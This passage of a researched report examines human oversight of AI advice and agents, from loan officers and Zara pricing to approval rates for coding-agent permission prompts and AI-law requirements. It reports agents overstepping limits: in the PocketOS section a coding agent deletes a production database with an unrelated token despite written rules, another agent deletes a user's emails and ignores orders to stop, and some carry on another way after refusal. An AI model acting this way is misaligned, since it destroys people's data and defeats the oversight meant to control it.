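The −0.5% does not mean that the lender would have done better by following the AI. For most of these loans, following it would have meant not lending and using the money elsewhere. The estimate also favours the AI by assuming that borrowers would have accepted its higher interest rates, and favours the officers by assuming that smaller loans would have been no easier to repay. It excludes rejected applications, so it counts neither the profit lost when an officer rejected a good borrower whom the AI had recommended nor the money saved when an officer rejected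 a bad one.

### Information, favours and fatigue

The study is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse. Officers had to justify their decisions in writing, and many of their comments contained soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. One officer noted that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest.

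On 1 July 2024 the company also began to give equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. Until then the evaluations had not explicitly counted loan quality, and a large screen showed officers in real time how many loans their colleagues were approving.

| Difference in the officer's contribution, in percentage points | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
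|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 | −1.58 | −0.40 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' usual pace that day | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Approval falls in the last official working hour on Friday | −0.63 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
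| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Approval falls in the busiest hours of the day | −0.24 | about 0 | −0.65 |

(Each row compares loans with that feature to other loans. The July–December figures for shared home province and Friday could be due to chance.)

After the change, soft information helped more and personal ties did less harm, but falling behind colleagues, complicated cases and busy hours did more harm than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that focusing on quality takes more mental effort, so officers tire sooner. That is plausible, but the new rules applied to everyone on the same day. Without a comparison group, something else that changed in mid-2024 could explain the results.

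A more basic problem is that several rows in the table may reflect differences between borrowers rather than the officers' judgement. The researchers compare the officer's terms and the AI's terms for the same borrower, but this doesn't remove the effect of those differences. Officers usually lent more than the AI proposed, and a larger loan earns more from a reliable borrower and loses more on an unreliable one. Borrowers with supportive families may repay more often, and borrowers with debts elsewhere may default more often. The officers' contribution would then differ between these groups even if the officers had ignored family support and other debts.

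The effects of the time of day are harder to attribute to the borrowers, who probably don't become less reliable at 4 p.m. However, the effects of busy hours and of the half hour before dinner are among the smallest in the study, and they could be due to chance once the researchers include all the factors together. These factors, along with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so the company couldn't use them to predict which particular loan would go wrong.

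Information and favours both seemed to matter more when officers overruled the AI's recommendation to deny a loan. Among those loans, an explained lawsuit was associated with a contribution 1.07 points higher, compared with 0.16 points higher among loans the AI had recommended approving. Sharing a home province with the officer was associated with a contribution 1.62 points lower, compared with 0.49 points lower. A lender could let officers keep the power to reverse denials but send applicants from an officer's home province to a different officer.

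### Clearing the racks at Zara

The loan officers were responding partly to how the company judged them, but staff can depart from good advice even when their pay rewards following it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied this at the fashion retailer Zara, using records of clearance sales from 2010 to 2013. The software, much older than the Chinese lender's, forecast demand and calculated the markdowns that would bring in the most revenue. Each country's manager could change these markdowns.

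In a 2008 pilot, Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software's recommendations. In the clearance sale for autumn and winter 2010, they followed them 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% of the time in franchise countries. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

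These managers knew the fashion trade, but the software's approach to pricing was new to them. Their old rule, which can lose money, was to cut a price if the stock would not run out before the end of the sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 70 of them at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 rather than €3,000, but leaves 30 coats on the racks, where everyone can see them. Managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week that the stock was likely to last.

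The old rule also merged price categories so that there were fewer prices to set. Each extra category made managers 2.6 points more likely to depart from the advice in countries with Zara's own stores, but 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries, though the franchise result is weaker. A heavier workload therefore seems to have led some managers to return to their old habits and others to leave more to the software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own stores, who all set prices at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of their colleagues.

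Zara changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a score for the revenue each manager had earned so far, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's score from the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the advice then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A score of 62, for example, is hard for a manager to interpret without knowing that last year's was 58.

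Franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their use of it most, by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by about 5 points. Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high figures to move back towards the average on their own, but this cannot easily explain the overall rise. The managers of Zara's own stores are an imperfect comparison group because they had helped to improve the screen.

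Managers who overrode the advice more often earned less revenue, according to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). This alone is weak evidence that the overrides did harm, because managers may have overruled the software most in countries where clothes were hardest to sell. But the pilot also suggests that overrides did harm, and the managers' preference for clearing stock is a good reason to expect lower revenue.

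### Costs the software leaves out

Staff who override a system can look just as stubborn when they are right. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) examined orders for 19,417 item-store combinations at five supermarkets, which also used an older kind of software. Store managers regularly moved orders that the system had scheduled for busy days to earlier, quieter days.

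The system did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store. Suppose it orders 40 cases of bottled water for Saturday. At three minutes a case, unpacking and shelving them takes two hours on a day when staff are needed at the tills. If the manager orders the water for Wednesday instead, the store holds it for three more days, but staff can shelve it while the shop is quiet. A head office that judged the manager's change only by its effect on stock would count it as a mistake.

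The researchers used the managers' changes to build a better ordering method, which spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had while keeping about the same amount of stock. The best use of a repeated override is probably to build the managers' reason for it into the software, so that they no longer have to move the same orders every week.

Amazon's warehouse managers have made a similar complaint about software that recommends where staff should work. The system checks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says these figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models.

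Business Insider made the documents public, along with internal chat messages about the system. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) relays Business Insider's report that some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn the automation off or altered time records to hide extra hours. Managers objected that the software could pull people away from urgent work and did not account for individual workers' strengths, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

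According to one planning document, Amazon could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations, and made enforcement its goal for 2026. Amazon rejects the report's premise, telling Business Insider that it was testing the system in a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

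The published accounts give no override rate and don't measure whether the overrides helped, so they can't show who was right. Amazon's planners are right that nobody can see the results of a staffing plan that managers never carry out, but the company could measure those results by enforcing the plan on a random selection of shifts. The hidden hours are a more serious problem. If a manager records six people in an area where eight are working, the software's data will show that six can do the job, and its next recommendation may be even further off. Strict enforcement would give managers more reason to hide hours, unless they also had an accepted way to object.

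### Explaining decisions that staff cannot change

In 2017, a large German bank went further than Amazon's planners proposed and gave an AI full control over whether customers got loans and on what terms. Its loan consultants, who used to make these decisions, now enter the customer's data and click a button marked "make a decision". They cannot overrule the result, but they still have to explain it to the customer.

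Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, followed the bank from January 2019 to January 2025. Their research there included about 31 days of observation, as well as interviews or informal conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers. When the AI rejects an application, it gives the consultant a page of bullet points that approximate its reasons. Consultants often could not make sense of them. One described an applicant whom the AI rejected for an "unstable financial situation" despite an above-average income and no debts.

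Many consultants hid the page from the customer and made up reasons, such as a poor credit history or a new income threshold due to inflation. One remarked that the customer had no way of knowing. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. When he replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about.

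The consultants were trying to protect their standing, because they feared that customers would see no reason to visit a bank employee who only typed their details into a computer. Yet their explanations could damage that standing. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports that several customers noticed the consultants' uncertainty, and that some moved to a competitor. A customer given a false reason may also spend months trying to fix a credit record that was never the problem.

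The consultants had little chance to find out that their explanations weren't working. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and puzzled customers tended to defer to the consultant or try another bank. Mayer and colleagues found a different pattern at a plant-breeding company where an AI selects seeds. The seed sorters also began by hiding the AI's output, and gave their supply chain managers vague answers about the seeds' colour. But they dealt constantly with the same managers, who questioned and challenged them. Over time, the sorters began to use the AI's output in these conversations.

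The study shows that a record of decisions can mislead. The bank's system would show staff agreeing with the AI in every case, even though some of them thought its decisions made no sense. The study does not measure how often consultants invented reasons or how many customers left, and other banks may differ.

Banks can limit what front-desk staff decide and still give them a way to get unclear cases reviewed. The research institute HIIG describes a lender where these employees have no authority over clear-cut cases, but the system sends unclear ones to risk analysts. One adviser there recalled doubting that a couple on parental leave could get a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process the application by hand. Even if the application had been rejected, the adviser could have asked the caseworker for the real reason.

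### What to log

A company that wants to know whether its overrides help should log the tool's advice, the person's initial view, the reason for any change, the final decision and the outcome. Zara's records contained the recommended price and the final one, but not the price the manager had in mind beforehand. When the two prices matched, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell whether the software had changed the manager's mind. The Chinese lender's officers read the AI's report before meeting the applicant, so their own initial view is missing too.

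Here is what three days might look like in the convenience store's log, if the shop earns 6 yuan on each boxed lunch it sells and loses 4 yuan on each one it throws away:

| | Advice | First view | Final order | Reason | Outcome | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 28 | 22 | 22 | "Quiet start to the week" | Sold out at 12:10 | Between −36 and +24 yuan |
| Wednesday | 24 | 30 | 24 | – | 19 sold | Following the tool gained 24 yuan |
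| Friday | 28 | 36 | 36 | "Event next door" | 33 sold | Overriding the tool gained 18 yuan |

Friday's override clearly raised profit. The shop sold 33 lunches and threw away 3, for a profit of 186 yuan (33 × 6 − 3 × 4). With the recommended 28, it would have sold them all and made 168 yuan. On Wednesday the manager followed the tool, so a log without the manager's first view would show only agreement. If the log includes that view, the company can see that the advice prevented an order of 30, which would have wasted six more lunches.

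It is unclear whether cutting Monday's order helped, because nobody knows how many customers came after the lunches ran out. If none came, the cut saved the shop 24 yuan of waste. If at least six more wanted lunch, it cost the shop 36 yuan in lost profit. In general, the log shows whether a manager was right to raise an order, but not whether a manager was right to cut one if the item then sold out. The sell-out time helps, since a shop that runs out at 12:10 has probably lost more sales than one that runs out at 14:00.

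Loan decisions are harder to assess, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could approve small loans for a small random share of borderline applicants and accept any losses.

Staff should log their reason for a change before anyone knows the outcome, or they will be tempted to improve the reason afterwards. The company can then compare overrides marked "event next door" with those marked "quiet start to the week" and may find that only the first kind improves results. Staff should also be able to record disagreement with a decision they can't change. At the German bank, a button for this could have shown managers which rejections made no sense to their consultants. Staff will use it honestly only if disagreeing does not count against them, but supervisors in the bonus experiment penalised people who departed from the AI's advice.

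The outcome has to cover everything the company cares about. For the supermarkets, that means handling time as well as stock, and for a lender, defaults as well as the number of loans.

Even with a good log, a company needs time to draw conclusions, because the results of individual decisions vary widely. At the Chinese lender, the standard deviation of officers' contributions was about 6.8 percentage points. A company would need about 1,500 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.5%, but the lender's officers approved an average of only 792 each in 2024. A year's log would therefore be too little to rank individual officers reliably, but the lender could pool their loans to learn which reasons for overriding the AI tend to be good.

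## Agents that act on approval: usage data and incidents

The records from Zara and the Chinese lender pair one recommendation with one decision. AI agents are harder to follow because one instruction can start many steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. An instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

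Suppose the convenience store manager tells an agent to stock up for a holiday weekend. The agent might check the shelves, compare suppliers, email one of them about a discount, place several orders and schedule the payments. The manager now gets a series of approval prompts (send this email, submit this form, pay this invoice) instead of a number to judge, such as 24 lunches. Each prompt can look reasonable even if the plan as a whole is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. For example, a third order for iced tea looks the same as the first unless the prompt mentions the other two.

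Mistakes are also harder to undo when an agent acts than when it only recommends. A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it, but nobody can unsend an email to a supplier. In a small study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants found that confirming an agent's work only at the end was not enough, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

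### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands.

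Experienced users let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic research reposted by The Greek Courier. This is probably because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift towards running without approval may just reflect users changing their settings over time.

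*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's approval because they went beyond what Codex could do freely. Approving them at 20 seconds each would take four hours. The paper lists lack of expertise and fatigue among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand.

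Many of these users are programmers. Computing is the largest occupational group in Anthropic's data, and the fastest-growing groups outside it are management, sales and legal occupations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Codex is spreading fastest outside its original audience of software developers, and that more than 10% of its users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Claude Cowork is a similar tool for office workers. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes 1.2 million sessions from over 600,000 organisations, with about half of the sessions used for business operations and writing.

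The approval rates come from coding agents, so store managers might approve requests at different rates. A purchase order is easier to read than a computer command, but a store manager may know less than a coding agent's user about what happens after giving approval.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, and someone who clicks yes without reading approves 100%. The approval rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well people check. It could be high because the agent proposes sensible actions, because nobody reads the prompts, or both.

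To try to separate these explanations, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated check, a separate AI that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

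The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and a developer protecting a real database might well read more carefully. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, a result as low as 13.6% is hard to explain unless many testers were not reading the prompts. If one request in 200 is harmful, a person who handles 200 requests a day and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones would approve, on average, about six harmful requests every seven days.

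Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Approval can fail because of uninformative prompts as well as fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. The shop's equivalent is a prompt that reads "Submit form to supplier?" without mentioning that the form orders 240 lunches.

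Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people under pressure to deliver may approve requests just to keep working. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to stop asking about may then treat a rushed approval as a sign that the user doesn't want to be asked.

A company can test how well its staff check requests by planting a few that are wrong but harmless, such as an invoice for goods it never ordered, with the payment secretly blocked. It should also record how long each prompt stays on the screen and how often staff later reverse an approval. It can also compare approval rates for different types of request. If staff approve 97% of 10-yuan refunds and 97% of changes to a supplier's bank details, they probably aren't reading either.

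### PocketOS and the request nobody saw

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which customers relied on, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

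PocketOS had given the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it also let the holder delete the live data.

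Railway's own version of events is largely the same. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that it wasn't obvious which one to pick. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested directly by software took effect immediately.

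Approval fatigue played no part, because no one received an approval prompt. PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked, but nothing enforced them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The press gave this "confession" a lot of attention, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, and the token and the missing delay explain much more of what happened.

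The deletion appeared to have removed the backups too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site, so PocketOS lost about two days of normal business but not its data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software (Railway, 2026, *Undoable volume deletes*).

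Crane runs a software company and still didn't know what the token could do. A shop owner who connects an agent to a bank account or a supplier's website is even less likely to know what that access allows.

Most agent activity is still in software engineering, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which probably explains why the best-documented failures are too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes one exception. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. As at PocketOS, the only safeguard was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

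### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. The paper gives the example of an accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders, recommends whether to pay and schedules payments. A human manager must approve the payments before any money leaves.

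They then ran an experiment to see whether the label changes how carefully managers check drafts. The analysis covers 813 managers, who had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. Everyone in the same field saw the same drafts. The researchers randomly told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

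Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did seem to matter among managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
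| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

(The right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the average in the left-hand one.)

Wiles and colleagues describe the first row as a 16% fall in error catching, but that score also drops when managers flag correct items. The share of errors managers found fell by 18% (about 7 percentage points, from roughly 39%). That is probably where BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gets its figure of 18% fewer errors caught.

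This evidence is limited. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each label. Their organisations also differed from the others, for example by being larger on average. The researchers found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but a second experiment with more such managers would be far more convincing.

The extra requests for review may not be a bad sign either. Wiles says that managers were "kicking it down the road" (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). However, the experiment paid managers who requested a review after finding fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who requested one after finding more. Managers who thought they were checking an AI employee did worse work, but they made the right choice about whether to request a review roughly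 17 percentage points more often than those who thought they were checking a tool. In a real company, these requests help only if the second reviewer doesn't assume that the first one was careful.

### Limits, undo and a named owner

The most reliable safeguard is to make a harmful action impossible. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a technical boundary around what the agent can reach, with rules on when it must ask before crossing it. In the shop, the agent could have a login that lets it order from existing suppliers but not add a supplier, change bank details or delete records. Spending limits should apply to the day's total as well as to each order, because an agent with only a per-order limit of 1,000 yuan can still spend 5,000 yuan by placing five orders.

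Refusing an agent's requests is less reliable than limiting what it can do. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way. Others described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. For example, an agent that can order only from approved suppliers can still order far more than the business needs.

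Non-expert users may not set firm limits when left to choose. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on an AI reviewer. A third set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

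People who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve or reject each action and 54% for the AI reviewer (both calculated from the reported differences). The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. A company should therefore probably set the most important limits itself.

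(The 60% looks far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but these participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third of them were unwanted. Rare problems are much easier to miss.)

Actions that the agent must be able to take can often be made reversible. For example, the shop's software could hold orders until an evening cut-off and save emails as drafts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students, found that whether participants wanted to confirm an action depended more on whether it could be undone than on the stakes. A 5,000-yuan order that the manager can cancel until 6 p.m. may indeed need less attention than a 500-yuan payment that goes through immediately, but only if someone checks the order before the deadline.

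Wiles recommends naming one person to answer for each agent's mistakes, so that nobody can blame the software. That person must be able to change the agent's permissions and have time to review its work, because otherwise they would be blamed for mistakes they had no way to prevent or catch.

### Two hundred requests a day

Even when an agent has good limits, a person still has to review some of its requests and can only give them so much attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goals with an agent while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. Reviewing by stakes means giving the most attention to requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

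Suppose that an agent handling orders, refunds and supplier emails for a chain of shops makes 200 requests a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A manager who spends 20 seconds on each needs 67 minutes. Spending three minutes on the riskiest 20 takes an hour, and the other 180 go ahead unread. Let's say that a 20-second look catches 20% of harmful requests and a three-minute review catches 80%. These rates are invented, and the result depends on how many of the harmful requests end up among the 20:

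| Harmful requests among the 20 reviewed | Caught in three-minute reviews | Caught at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 (risk sorted well) | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 of 10 (no better than random) | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The longer reviews catch more only if the sorting puts over a quarter (20% ÷ 80%) of the harmful requests into the group of 20. If the sorting is no better than random, the manager would catch more by glancing at every request.

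If the manager tires and catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 but 5% after that, as the testers roughly did, the average over 200 is 8%. Glancing at all 200 requests then catches 0.8 harmful ones a day, no more than reviewing a random 20 properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which sending more requests to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome less safe, though it did not test this on people.

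The size of the damage matters as well. If nine of the harmful requests would cost 100 yuan each and the tenth 10,000 yuan, glancing at everything prevents an expected loss of 2,180 yuan (20% of 10,900). Sorting that finds only the tenth prevents 8,000 yuan (80% of 10,000). The chain should rank requests by likely loss, using facts such as the amount, whether anyone can undo the action and whether the supplier is new, rather than the agent's own description. The PocketOS agent was supposedly fixing a problem in a test environment, which sounds harmless, but a rule that sent every deletion to a person would have stopped it.

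For the 20 requests that reach the manager, a choice between yes and no may not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent platform offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions, but can also return control to the person to change details or add information. The manager could then cut an order from 240 lunches to 24 instead of rejecting it and hoping the agent's next attempt is better.

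The chain also has to check the sorting, because nobody would otherwise look at the other 180 requests. The manager could review five of them at random each day, which would take another 15 minutes. If two of the 180 are harmful, the manager would find about one every 20 days on average, so the chain would need several months to tell whether the sorting is getting better or worse. It could find out sooner by planting requests.

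## What the law requires of human review

A chain of shops can decide how closely its managers check an order for boxed lunches, but it has less freedom when a tool affects somebody's job or loan. Some laws require a competent person to oversee such a tool, while others give people extra rights if nobody really reviewed the decision about them.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is strictest about the uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Stock ordering is not classified as high-risk, but software that assigns shifts can be. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a retailer whose software ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they accept shifts, then gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked workers. This software is high-risk because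 it affects people's pay, while a tool that matches office workers with free desks is not high-risk.

The credit category covers tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness. DLA Piper (2026) notes that software for money-laundering checks usually falls outside it because its purpose is different. A tool that scores only companies should fall outside it too, though a sole trader is harder to classify.

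A company cannot take a tool out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. The Commission treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which summarises draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that schedules interviews or confirms a lawyer's bar membership is exempt on these grounds.

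For high-risk tools, the Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the tool, and the deployer, the business that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret and reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning did not protect the weaker Kenyan businesses from losses.

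Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the tool to make or help make decisions about them. The Act requires two trained people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, but it has no such rule for hiring or credit.

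These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. Only one standard for high-risk AI, covering providers' quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only provided more time.

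Many older tools will be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties even after the new dates. The duties will apply to a privately used tool that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. If a vendor first sells a shortlisting tool in 2026 and does not change its design, an employer could start using it in 2028 without either of them taking on the duties. Vendors update AI products often, so how many tools are covered will depend heavily on which updates regulators consider significant.

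Every business that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A European convenience store chain would have to support its managers' AI literacy if its ordering software counts as AI.

### When a score is already a decision

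While the AI Act's duties are on hold, people in the EU can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

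European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by just having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, the decision still counts as automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

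The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without this rule, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the agency would have had no duty to explain it and the lender, which makes the final decision, usually doesn't know.

The court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score before a lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. But the bank's staff could review applications carefully and still usually agree with the score, so a court would need to know what else they looked at. The ruling concerned only credit scores, but the same reasoning could cover a software company that ranks job applicants for employers.

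### Britain, California and New York City

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026 with rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant automated decisions more freely, although stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

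Under British law, a decision counts as automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase in detail, but companies must consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is meaningful, and ministers can add further rules. In earlier, more concrete guidance on AI, the data regulator expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it against all the available input data and other relevant factors.

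California's privacy regulations have the clearest test of human review. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, lending and housing. They do not cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must tell people about the tool beforehand, explain its use on request and let them opt out. In some cases the business does not have to offer the opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply mainly to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data.

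By contrast, New York City's law on hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, does not require human review. It applies when an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer must have the tool independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

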